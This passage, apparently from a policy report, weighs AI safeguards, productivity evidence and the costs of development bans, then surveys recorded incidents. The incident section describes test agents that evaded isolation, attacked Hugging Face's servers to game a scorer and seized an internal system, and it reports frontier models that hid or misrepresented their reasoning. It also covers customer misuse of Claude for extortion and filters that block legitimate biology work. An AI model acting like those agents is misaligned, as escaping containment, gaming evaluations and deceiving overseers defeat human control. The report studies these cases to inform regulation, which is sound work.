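Even independent tests can overstate or understate a model's ability. AISI found in 2026 that models cheated in all its hacking evaluations, which can make a score misleading. It also found that raising the limit on computation during a test changes the measured ability, so a test with a low limit may miss what a well-funded attacker could do.

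### What safeguards stop and whom they obstruct

Safeguards on the 2025 models delayed people more reliably than they stopped them. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information that could be used for harm with safeguards in place. Half of the RAND participants with AI were refused at least once, and 40% of those needed at least three follow-ups.

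Newer safeguards are stricter. Anthropic's Fable 5 uses classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and pass anything suspect to a weaker model from the company's Opus series. Fable made no progress on hacking tasks when Anthropic tested the classifiers without trying to evade them. AISI's testers have still found failures in every system they examined, although finding them took about forty times as much expert effort for one model as for another released six months earlier.

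Protection also varies a great deal by subject and by company. AISI found it strongest against biological misuse. It also found almost no relation between a model's capability and its resistance to attack, with capability accounting for less than 10% of the variation. The effort a company puts into safeguards appears to matter most. That strengthens the case for a release rule with a minimum standard, because competition to build better models won't by itself produce better safeguards.

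The rarer harmful requests are, the more legitimate requests a filter blocks for each harmful one it stops. Suppose that ten requests in a million come from would-be attackers, and a filter catches 95% of these while wrongly blocking 1% of the rest. It would block nine or ten attackers' requests and about 10,000 legitimate ones. Loosening the filter would let more of both through, which is the misuse-use tradeoff.

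Fable's safeguards affected biologists far more than most users. By Anthropic's figures, they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average at launch. But the model was nearly useless to biologists, because the company had deliberately blocked almost all biology. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), an August update cut biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85%, mostly by allowing ordinary questions about health and education. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked, so professional biologists still could not use the model for research or drug development.

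Neither figure measures how often the filter wrongly refuses requests. The 5% includes requests that should have been blocked, and the 85% compares two versions of the filter without showing how many mistakes remain. Some of the blocked work is also unusually valuable. Anthropic's own protein designers sped up parts of drug design about tenfold with Mythos 5.

If all sessions were equally valuable and a blocked session lost all its value, a 5% trigger rate would give up 5% of the benefit. If the blocked sessions were worth ten times as much as the others, it would give up about 34%. In the earlier break-even comparison, with a benefit of 100 and a misuse loss of 300, safeguards would then have to stop 78% of misuse to beat a perfect ban, up from 68%. Blocking valuable sessions therefore weakens the case for regulating use, but in this example it does so less than letting misuse through.

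The real loss is smaller, because a blocked user still gets an answer from the weaker model. This is less safe than refusing outright, because Anthropic treats Opus 5, the model that had taken over blocked biology requests by August, as capable of helping with known weapons. Switching to Opus 5 removes only the extra danger of the stronger model, and other safeguards have to handle the rest.

Running the filters also takes computing power. Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 at the same price, $10 per million units of text going in and $50 per million coming out, so customers pay no visible surcharge for the fuller safeguards, though this doesn't show what they cost the company to run. Business customers lose some privacy, because Anthropic keeps all traffic on models of this class for 30 days to look for attacks. Anthropic also estimated that waiting for a more precise biology filter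 would have delayed Fable's release by weeks or months.

### Access for vetted professionals

Vetting users, instead of restricting what everyone may ask, can recover some of the work lost to safeguards. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders in April 2026, and later gave the same group Mythos 5 with its hacking safeguards lifted. This removes the filter's main drawback for these users, who can find a weakness in software and test whether an attacker could exploit it.

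Biologists waited longer for access. In August, Anthropic was still limiting most of them to Opus models while it set up a programme with the US government and enrolled the first participants. By the time Mythos 5.2 was released, both life scientists and security teams could apply through verification programmes (Anthropic, *Claude Mythos 5.2*).

How much of the loss such tiers recover depends on who is admitted. If those admitted accounted for 80% of the value of the blocked work, the 34% loss in the example would shrink to about 7%. Large laboratories with compliance staff will probably qualify more easily than a small company or a university in a poor country, so the remaining loss would fall on people who already have fewer alternatives.

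Vetting is also weakest against a qualified person with bad intentions. In Anthropic's chemical tests, the model gave more help to users with more expertise. The professionals with the best claim to access may therefore be able to do the most with it, and a university post is poor evidence of someone's motives. Logging and continued monitoring can reduce this risk, but only while the provider runs the model.

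### Why the measures lapse once weights are public

Classifiers run as separate programs on the provider's computers, so someone who downloads a model can run it without them. Refusals are trained into the model's weights, which anyone who has a copy can alter. The developer also cannot fix flaws in copies it does not control. For these reasons, AISI found much less progress in protecting open-weight models than in protecting models that companies host.

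A developer can try to make a model safer before publishing it by removing dangerous material from its training data. This would be a more useful safeguard than a refusal, since it aims to keep the model from acquiring the dangerous ability at all. AISI tested such filtering on open-weight protein models and found it effective and selective, but not necessarily durable once someone trains the model further.

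Specialised tools are often less protected than chatbots. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found safeguards on only 3% of 375 biological AI tools. Of the highest-performing tools, 23% had high potential for misuse, and more than 60% of those were fully open. Rules for companies that sell access to general models would not cover these tools.

Safeguards on the leading models can still delay attackers. AISI uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the period before attackers can cheaply get a similar ability, when governments can strengthen defences and people can benefit from the models. In December 2025 it estimated that open models were four to eight months behind closed ones. A defence that takes three years to build would need a much longer buffer, so restrictions on use would have to be combined with limits on publishing model weights.

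The buffer can end early if a model is stolen. Anthropic thinks a highly sophisticated state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of getting Mythos 5's biological abilities without safeguards, for example by stealing the weights. It does not believe such states are prioritising this.

### Rare and determined attackers

The number of successful attacks depends on how many people try and how often they succeed. Trials provide evidence about the success rate, but only for volunteers with a fixed task and limited time. A real attacker might persist for years, recruit specialists or work for a state, but would also have to obtain materials and equipment in secret, a step that Hong and colleagues left out.

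A small trial can miss even a large change in a rare event. Suppose AI raised an attacker's chance of success from one in 1,000 to one in 200. A trial with 77 people in each group would most likely record no successes. Detecting this fivefold increase with reasonable reliability would take about 3,000 people per group, each working in a laboratory for as long as a real attempt lasts.

AI might also affect how many people attempt an attack. The RAND novices gained most at the start, where beginners often give up, and some of that gain may have come from increased motivation. But the researchers had recruited them and told them what to attack, so the trial did not measure how many people would consider an attack only because AI made it look easy.

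## Measured productivity gains and what a ban would give up

Economists have run experiments to measure how AI affects ordinary workers' productivity. Nearly all of these experiments used models that already exist, and many used models that are now out of date. The results therefore mostly describe benefits that would survive a ban on future development. Such a ban would give up the additional benefits of better models, which researchers can only infer. That loss would be the same whether a government imposed the ban because it feared misuse or because it feared loss of control.

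### Experiments on work with AI

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 customer-support agents whose company introduced an AI assistant in stages, so they could compare agents who had it with agents who did not yet have it. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* pools three experiments, at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company, in which a random group of software developers received a code-completion assistant. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and Galiani (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, gave 1,174 adults a business problem to work on online. The review *AI and jobs* (2025) describes an experiment in which Kenyan entrepreneurs received advice from GPT-4 over WhatsApp.

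METR ran a stricter test. Experienced developers chose real tasks from software projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. In August 2025, it began repeating the experiment with newer tools.

| People and work | Effect of AI | Who gained most |
|---|---|---|
| 5,172 customer-support agents | 15% more issues resolved per hour | Less experienced agents |
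| 4,867 developers at three companies | 26% more tasks completed | Less experienced developers |
| 1,174 adults solving a business problem | Better performance | Less educated people |
| 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs | None on average | High performers (revenue up 15%); low performers lost 8% |
| 16 experienced developers, early 2025 | Tasks took 19% longer | Not compared here |
| Ten of the same developers, later tools | Tasks took 18% less time | Not compared here |
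| 47 new developers, later tools | Tasks took 4% less time | Not compared here |

The 26% is imprecise, with a plausible range of about 6% to 46%. METR's two later results are compatible with no effect, but METR thinks they probably understate the gain. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take twenty.

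AI usually helped weaker workers most, perhaps because it gave them advice that stronger colleagues didn't need. The best support agents gained a little speed but lost a little quality. Among the Kenyan entrepreneurs, however, AI helped the stronger ones more. An entrepreneur has to judge which advice to follow, and a poor choice costs money.

Speed can also be a misleading measure. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes a field experiment at Alibaba in which AI made customer service faster and raised customers' ratings, but customers came back with unresolved problems as often as before. Workers' own impressions are even less reliable. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) reports that METR's first group believed AI had cut their time by 20% when it had added 19%. The same review describes a trial in which freelancers finished a small, self-contained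 program 56% faster with AI. Such a gain is a poor guide to work on existing projects, because an assistant may lack information about their history and quality standards.

Most of this research concerns assistants that answer questions or complete code. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) notes that the earlier studies it reviews did not isolate agents. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, who work at Microsoft, followed tens of thousands of the company's engineers as it introduced coding agents in early 2026 (*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, 2026). They estimate that adopters merged about 24% more pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) than they otherwise would have.

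This is a useful estimate of what stopping development would give up, because Microsoft's engineers had already had access to older AI assistants for several years. The 24% is roughly the gain from adding a newer kind of tool to the existing ones. But engineers chose whether to adopt the agents, and a merged change may be trivial or faulty. *Vibe Coding* (2026) cites a software vendor's data on 22,000 developers, whose individual gains persisted until at least May 2026. Time spent on review, bugs per developer and incidents per change all grew several times faster than those gains. A system that followed instructions more reliably would reduce the time spent checking its work, so better models could be worth more than their extra speed alone.

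### Companies and national economies

Large companies' accounts do not yet show much of this. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to score how deeply 510 large American companies had adopted AI from their annual reports from 2016 to 2025. In 2025, 11% had built AI deeply into their business and another 10% used it in production, up from a combined 5% in 2022. Two thirds of these adopters were technology companies.

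Yu and colleagues found no significant link between advanced AI adoption and revenue per employee. For companies outside the technology sector that had adopted AI deeply, the central estimate is almost exactly zero, but the plausible range runs from about 7% lower to 8% higher, so a useful gain is still possible. Companies at the pilot stage had about 4% less revenue per employee than comparable companies without AI.

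By contrast, profit margins outside technology were about 3 percentage points lower at the pilot stage and nearly 13 points higher after deep adoption. This fits a "J-curve", in which a company bears the costs of new systems and disruption before it benefits. However, very few companies outside technology had reached the deep stage, and successful companies may simply be better able to afford AI. Revenue per employee is also a crude measure of productivity, because revenue may not rise at all if AI makes a service cheaper to provide and competition forces companies to pass the saving on to customers.

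*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. More than 80% reported that AI had no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years, and a revised summary of the paper puts the figure at nine in ten. Although 69% of the companies used AI, the executives used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. They expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or a little under half a percentage point a year.

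American productivity has been growing faster, but AI is probably not the main reason. Output per hour outside farming rose 2.4% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). It has grown by 2.3% a year since late 2019, three years before ChatGPT's release, compared with 1.5% a year in the previous business cycle. In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude that AI's effect on national productivity has been small so far and that the recent improvement probably has older causes. They finished most of their analysis in June, before the strong third quarter.

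The sector that uses AI most shows early signs of a gain. FRED Blog's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that productivity there has grown much faster than usual, and much faster than in the wider economy, since generative AI arrived. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (2026) cites research suggesting that national accounts also miss part of the benefit because they understate quality improvements.

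### Why a large gain on a task can add little to output

Suppose AI saves 25% of the time on tasks that fill a fifth of a worker's day. The worker then saves 5% of the day. If a third of all workers use AI this way, the economy saves about 1.7% of its working time. If half of that time goes into extra production, output rises by about 0.8%. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how a 25% gain on a task can become a national gain too small to notice in a single year's statistics.

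The ILO's evidence review *The impact of GenAI on jobs, productivity and work organization* finds that workers seem to take the time AI saves them mainly as leisure at work or spend it on tasks that AI doesn't affect. Leisure is a real benefit, but it does not increase output. Other gains are lost at the next stage of the work. If programmers write code twice as fast but the people who approve it work at the same speed, most of the extra code just waits for approval.

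*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) models work as a sequence of steps in which each handover between a person and AI reduces the company's gain. The gain therefore depends on the order of the steps as well as on how many of them AI can do. If AI can do the first and third steps but not the second, a person has to take over for the second step and then hand the work back. A somewhat better model that can also do the second step would remove both handovers. A ban that stopped a modest improvement in capability could therefore give up a large gain.

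Other obstacles would remain even with much better models. *Harder Than the Task* (2026) distinguishes technical from organisational difficulty and warns that technical progress may add little productivity if AI does not also improve at organisational tasks. Companies can work on some of these problems with the systems they already have. In late April 2026, only about a fifth of American companies had used AI in any business function during the previous two weeks, according to census figures that Yu and colleagues cite. A development ban that left existing models available would therefore still allow years of growth from wider adoption and better organisation. This means a short ban would give up less growth than a comparison between today's models and future ones suggests.

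### Growth forecasts and the work that stays human

In 2024, Daron Acemoglu, who helped develop the adoption model discussed earlier, made one of the lowest forecasts of AI's effect on growth. He multiplied the savings measured on individual tasks by the share of the economy's tasks that AI seemed likely to affect within ten years. *Regulating AI*, by the Harvard economist Jason Furman, gives a range of 0.1 to 1 percentage point of extra productivity growth a year, with Acemoglu's estimate at the bottom.

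*Miracle or Myth?*, an OECD paper, also starts from measured gains on tasks, then accounts for likely adoption rates and links between industries. It forecasts that AI will add 0.4 to 0.9 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth over ten years.

The national data have not yet proved Acemoglu wrong, but his inputs are out of date. They came from early assistants, before agents could take over whole software jobs, and METR's results for the same developers have since moved from a slowdown towards a speed-up. Forecasts built from measured task gains are also of little use for estimating what a development ban would give up, because they mostly project the spread of tools that the ban would leave in place.

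Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, consider AI that can replace human workers in most or all jobs. They define explosive growth as growth in world output of more than 30% a year. They give it about an even chance of happening by the end of this century, but warn against confidence in that estimate.

Their forecast differs from the low ones mainly in assuming that almost no essential work has to be done by people. Suppose AI did 90% of the work in an economy instantly and for free, but people still had to do the other 10%. Output per worker could then rise at most tenfold, however good the AI became. If AI could do the last 10% too, companies could spend their profits on more AI workers, whose output would pay for still more, so the workforce could grow in a way that human populations do not.

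In one of Erdil and Besiroglu's models, this happens even without new inventions. Growth exceeds 30% a year if the cost of an AI worker is below

$150,000 × s^(10/7),

where s is the share of income that the economy saves and invests. They estimate the cost at about $15,000, assuming that AI software becomes as efficient as the human brain, so saving 20% of income would be enough. Scarce land or energy could still slow growth, as could a long wait for AI to master the remaining jobs.

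Regulation could also prevent explosive growth, but Erdil and Besiroglu think this would generally require lasting global coordination. If only one country banned development, it would fall behind, while the rest of the world could still have most of the growth. The growth depends on AI that can do nearly every job, so a ban on highly capable general systems would give up almost all of it.

### Cancer screening and mathematics

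Some benefits hardly appear in output figures. Furman argues that regulators should count the harm from slower AI development, such as cancer deaths from delayed drug discovery, alongside the harm from AI itself.

Breast-cancer screening provides unusually good evidence of a health benefit from AI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women. Radiologists with AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, while pairs of radiologists without it detected 73.8%, and the AI group had no more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common with AI, though chance could explain that difference. Earlier results from the trial showed that AI cut the work of reading the images by 44%.

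The screening software is a narrow tool, so a ban on highly capable general-purpose models would not take it away. The trial supports Aguirre's claim that limited tools could supply much of what people want, at least where a task is as well defined as reading a scan.

The year's most striking mathematical results came from frontier models. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (May 2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In November, a mathematician at Anthropic used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. In December, an internal Anthropic model settled the invariant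 subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces, according to Matemáticas y sus fronteras.

A development ban at the end of 2025 would probably have prevented or delayed these results. A rule that only restricted public release would not have stopped at least two of them, because they came from unreleased models. A ban starting now would keep the existing proofs and could let mathematicians continue using current models, but it would give up solutions to problems that only better models can solve. Nobody can reliably estimate the value of those solutions. Most mathematicians would value a proof even if it added nothing to economic output for decades, as may happen.

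### The cost of a five-year delay

Suppose that more capable AI would raise annual growth from 2% to 3%, and that a ban delays this by five years. Without the ban, output would be 15.9% higher after five years. With it, output would be 10.4% higher, which leaves it 4.8% below the level it could have reached:

1 − (1.02/1.03)^5 = 4.8%.

If growth is then 3% in both cases, the gap never closes. World output is roughly $100 trillion today, so the loss would be about $5.5 trillion in the fifth year and $8.6 trillion in the twentieth, before inflation.

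The loss would be much smaller if the economy caught up after the ban. If it grew at 4% for the five years after the ban, it would almost return to its original path by year ten. The gap would also close if AI raised growth for only ten years, because the delayed boost would continue for five years after the original one would have ended.

| What happens | Gap after 5 years | Gap after 10 years | Gap after 20 years | Total loss over 20 years |
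|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Five-year ban, no catch-up | 4.8% | 4.8% | 4.8% | 86% of a year's output |
| Five-year ban, then 4% growth for five years | 4.8% | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | About 24% |
| Five-year ban, AI boost lasts only ten years | 4.8% | 4.8% | 0 | 48% |
| Permanent ban | 4.8% | 9.3% | 17.7% | 192% |

Catching up is more plausible after a delay in use than after a halt to development, because the technology can keep improving during the delay. Even during a halt, though, chips may continue to improve and companies may learn to use older models better.

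These figures also assume that the ban blocks the whole extra percentage point of growth. If existing systems would supply half of it anyway, the five-year loss falls to 2.4%. With Acemoglu's figure of 0.1 points, the loss would be at most 0.5%. If the ban instead delayed growth of 30% a year, output after five years would be about 70% lower than without it. The output lost to a delay therefore depends far more on whether AI will soon replace most human work than on anything the experiments have measured so far.

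These losses of output leave out the deaths during a delay that Bostrom counts, which later growth cannot make up for.

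## Misuse, accidents and withheld models on record

The uplift trials used volunteers and simulated targets. Since 2025, AI companies and outside investigators have also documented real attacks, one serious accident and several decisions to withhold a model or a discovery, and customers were not always the source of the danger.

| Case | Stage at which the danger arose | Kind of danger |
|---|---|---|
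| Break-in at Hugging Face, July 2026 | Testing | Loss of control |
| Crime and espionage using Claude, 2025–2026 | Customer use | Misuse |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Release | Misuse |
| Weaknesses in cryptography, December 2026 | Testing | Misuse of the findings |
| The strongest unreleased models, November 2026 | Internal use | Mostly loss of control |

### The break-in at Hugging Face

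OpenAI tests how well its models can hack before deciding what safeguards they need. In July 2026 it set hacking exercises for tens of thousands of AI agents in a closed environment, with the usual safeguards off to measure the models' full ability. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data.

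The agents did this to get a better score. Some of the exercises were impossible because of flaws in the test, and agents stuck on them looked for ways to fool the automated scorer. Within hours they had worked out the answers, but they assumed the scorer would also check how they had found them. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI was not running that check, so the answers the agents already had would have passed.

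OpenAI states in its technical report on the incident that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI had missed several warnings. Agents had been leaving each other messages since May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm about one of the hacking tests, but the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken control of an internal system, shut it down and made repairs. Testing resumed two days later. OpenAI noticed the next suspicious activity on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had announced a break-in by an unknown attacker, and connected the two events the following day.

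METR's findings contradict Kaplan's account of a model that carried out its assignment and reported the results. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks, but more than 90% of those already active on the message board joined it.

A rule about customers could not have prevented this attack, because there were no customers. A release rule would not have helped much either, because the model responsible for most of the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. Release rules may also require testing models without safeguards, so stricter rules could lead to more tests of this kind.

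A development ban could have prevented the break-in, but only if it covered far more than superintelligence. The prototype was about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was already selling and which also took part in the attack. A compute threshold low enough to block either model would probably have blocked both. A narrower rule on how companies contain and monitor their tests might have been enough, since OpenAI concludes that the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the activity as unsafe.

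The attack on Hugging Face is relevant to misuse, even though perfectly obedient agents would not have carried it out. It was evidence that hundreds of agents can share discoveries and break into a well-defended company with nobody directing them. OpenAI expects criminals to assemble such groups deliberately, and an obedient group would be more useful to them.

### Crime and espionage by customers

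Most of the public evidence on misuse by customers comes from developers' own threat reports. Security Management's *Cyber Crime at Scale* covers an August 2025 report in which Anthropic described ten cases of criminals using its model Claude. In the best-known case, an extortionist targeted 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, government bodies and religious institutions. According to Particle.news' *Anthropic Reports Real-World Criminal Use of Claude, Tightens Safeguards*, the extortionist used Claude to help decide how to get into networks and which data to steal, and to draft ransom demands of more than $500,000.

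A later report covers December 2025 to August 2026. Its cases include a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations and a group of Chinese undergraduates who produced hacking tools, according to CyberScoop. Reuters reported that AI carried out or coordinated most of the operations, and that people often only supervised. Some users worked for governments or on weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* mentions cases tied to China, Russia, Iran and Yemen.

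The largest count comes from 832 accounts that Anthropic banned. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* reports that 67.3% of them, or about 560, used AI to write malware, while only 6.5%, or about 54, used it to move around inside a network they had already entered. Writing malware is preparation, and many of the users behind those 560 accounts may never have harmed anyone. The smaller number is closer to a count of actual break-ins, though it may miss attackers who broke in but didn't use AI at that step.

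It is much less certain how much of the harm was due to AI. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) tries to judge how much AI helped by the speed, scale and depth of each operation, but it has no comparison group, and extortionists attacked hospitals before chatbots existed. The strongest evidence that AI helped is probably the number of victims one person could handle at once.

In all these cases the danger arose when customers used the model, and a provider can monitor that use for abuse and close accounts. Anthropic closed accounts, but only after discovering the misuse. If the extortionist's 17 targets were spread evenly over the month, closing the account after a week would have spared about 13 of them. A use restriction that requires faster detection could prevent considerable harm even if it never stops the first attack.

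A ban on superintelligence would have left these models legal. A development ban could have prevented the 2025 cases only by covering the ordinary coding assistants of the time, which would also have prevented much of the productivity gain that researchers have measured.

Closing an account also doesn't stop someone who can get the same abilities elsewhere. In the same report, Anthropic accuses the Chinese companies Moonshot and DeepSeek, among others, of trying to copy Claude's abilities. A foreign government that loses access to Claude may be able to use a domestic model instead, on terms it sets.

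### The restriction of Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it had trained a model too good at hacking to release. *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, a system known for its security. Anthropic gave access to 11 large organisations, such as Microsoft, Apple and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 others that maintain important software, so that they could repair their code before attackers had anything similar. It committed up to $100 million in free use of the model.

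The participants found flaws much faster than anyone could fix them. The first update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by 22 May. Anthropic had also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, which volunteers often maintain. It had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers, who had repaired 75 (14%). Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Many of the reports were only weeks old, so the share was bound to rise, but defenders benefit less from a head start if they can't use it to make repairs. In June, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

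Anthropic has a commercial interest in its models seeming unusually powerful, so outside checks on the claimed leap are important. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking tests and put Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. These tests mostly measure how well a model can exploit a known flaw. AISI also found the model to be a step up from earlier ones.

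The evidence on finding new flaws is weaker. In May, serious flaws recorded at 21 major organisations were 262% above their 2025 level, but the free credits had also led to far more searching. Epoch AI points out that older models might have found many of the same flaws if as much money had been spent on them. In curl, a widely used and heavily audited program, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. *Against credulous AI hype* objects to the widely repeated figure of a 72% success rate at exploiting flaws in the Firefox browser. The test left out some of the browser's critical defences, and nearly all the successes used two flaws that have since been repaired.

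The gain in exploitation alone seems to justify the restriction, because attackers need to exploit flaws as well as find them. But a seven-month lead is short compared with the years some organisations take to replace old software.

The danger would have come from releasing the model, and Anthropic's decision to delay release worked like a voluntary release rule. A legal rule could have imposed the same delay on every company. A worldwide development ban would have kept the model from both attackers and defenders, and the old flaws would have remained but been hard to find. If only law-abiding companies had stopped development, attackers might eventually have got such a model while defenders had none.

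### The guarded release of Fable 5

In the May update, Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough for the release of a model like Mythos. Eighteen days later it released Claude Fable 5, the publicly available version of Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that it had doubled the number of people working on safeguards in the month before launch and had deliberately set the filters to block many probably harmless requests. The safeguards may well have improved that quickly, but Anthropic judged its own progress while preparing to sell shares to the public.

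Researchers at Amazon soon found a way around one of the filters, and the US government responded with export controls that kept the model offline until 1 July. Anthropic found that weaker models given the same requests could identify the same software flaws. It still trained a new filter, which blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also stops more harmless programming work. If Anthropic's account is right, the new filter did more harm than good by Anderljung and Hazell's standard, because it hindered legitimate users and denied attackers almost nothing that they could not get elsewhere.

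Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had secretly limited Fable 5's usefulness for AI research and reversed the policy after a backlash that began within hours of the release. Customers cannot challenge a limit they don't know about, and they may mistake it for a weakness in the model.

OpenAI has since taken a similar approach with its Astra model, which it judged in September to have reached a "critical" level of hacking ability. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), the company planned a broad release but limited the model's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first.

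### Weaknesses in cryptography

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reports that researchers using Mythos Preview seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital documents, and improved an attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither finding affected any system in use, so publishing them carried little risk.

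On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced a more serious discovery. While testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the public faced no immediate threat and that the weaknesses did not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, designed to withstand quantum computers. They had told the US government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods. They now plan to move their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027 instead of several years from now.

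*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) recounts a confusing sequence of public warnings. On the Monday of that week, Anthropic had announced a different, theoretical attack on post-quantum cryptography, which independent cryptographers called impractical. On the Wednesday, the National Security Agency (NSA) urged everyone to upgrade at once, while a second government statement that day denied any "immediate and widespread threat". Cryptocurrency prices plunged. Vague warnings can themselves cause harm, but adding detail might help attackers find the vulnerability.

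This danger would exist even if AI were perfectly obedient, since the models were doing what researchers had asked. It also doesn't depend on releasing a model, because anyone who got the findings through theft or a leak could use them without the model. Rules about releases or customers would not have covered this case, but a duty to report such discoveries and keep them secure would have. The companies in effect did both voluntarily.

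The case for a ban is stronger here than in the customer cases. The move to post-quantum standards had already begun because of quantum computers, and a worldwide ban might have let people finish it before anyone found these weaknesses. A ban in one country would have been much less useful. Two companies made such discoveries independently within months, which suggests that a third could do the same, and a foreign developer might not warn anyone.

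Telling only a government has a drawback too. The NSA both gathers foreign intelligence and protects American systems, so it has reasons to exploit a weakness as well as to fix it. Because the methods are secret, outsiders can't easily check which it is doing.

### Whether building without releasing is safer

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported that in November 2026 many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. More than two dozen sources described models that were hard or even impossible to control in internal tests. Some of the models hid their reasoning or gave misleading accounts of it. Some insiders thought researchers could solve these problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Staff were also debating a middle course of continuing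 to build frontier models but using them only internally.

The sources were anonymous, and Mills does not say what share of the staff agrees with them. But they have seen models that outsiders have not, and neither company denied the substance of their claims. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The company added that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so had drawbacks, and that it had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security.

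Keeping a model internal protects people from misuse by customers. The 2025 extortionist could not have used a model that only Anthropic's staff could reach. This protection lasts as long as nobody steals the weights and no other company releases an equally capable model.

Withholding a model from release offers little protection against loss of control. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running inside OpenAI, with fewer safeguards than its customers' models have. An internal model also gets less outside scrutiny, so its flaws may go unnoticed for longer. Amazon's researchers could test Fable 5's filters because they had access to the model.

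When a company withholds an AI model, misuse by the company itself becomes a greater danger, as Howard warned. Hidden progress also makes restraint between rivals harder to sustain, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. The public would lose direct use of the AI but not all of its benefits, since the company could still publish proofs or sell medicines found with its help.

Someone who mainly fears criminals should therefore prefer a model that the company keeps internal to one it releases. For someone who fears a coup by an AI company, or AI that nobody can control, whether the model is trained matters more than whether it is released. If governments allow such models, they need rules on internal use, including inspections by people who don't work for the company.

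### Missing cases and quiet years

A single well-documented incident proves that something can happen, but nobody can work out how often it happens without a full count of incidents and of the occasions when one could have occurred, and neither count exists.

Companies decide much of what the public learns. OpenAI set the dates that METR's investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report. The two organisations agreed on seven questions and excluded OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation of the incident. The investigators had six days on site and relied heavily on OpenAI's models to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. They admit that in some drafting and redaction decisions they considered the risk that a harsh report would discourage companies from inviting outsiders again, though they stand by their conclusions. In the online discussion of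 *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, one reader suggested that the law should compel companies to accept an investigation once an incident is serious enough, which would remove most of this pressure.

The break-in was unusual in its scale, but other agents have escaped their test environments. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, Anthropic has reported similar incidents, and METR has documented dozens more across all the major AI companies. A company that looks harder for such behaviour will report more of it, so a long list may reflect good monitoring.

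An AI company's threat reports cover only the users it caught on models it hosts, so they omit almost everyone who runs an open-weight model privately. Successful prevention leaves even less evidence. A would-be attacker whose request is refused may give up or switch to another company's model, and the first company's records look the same in both cases.

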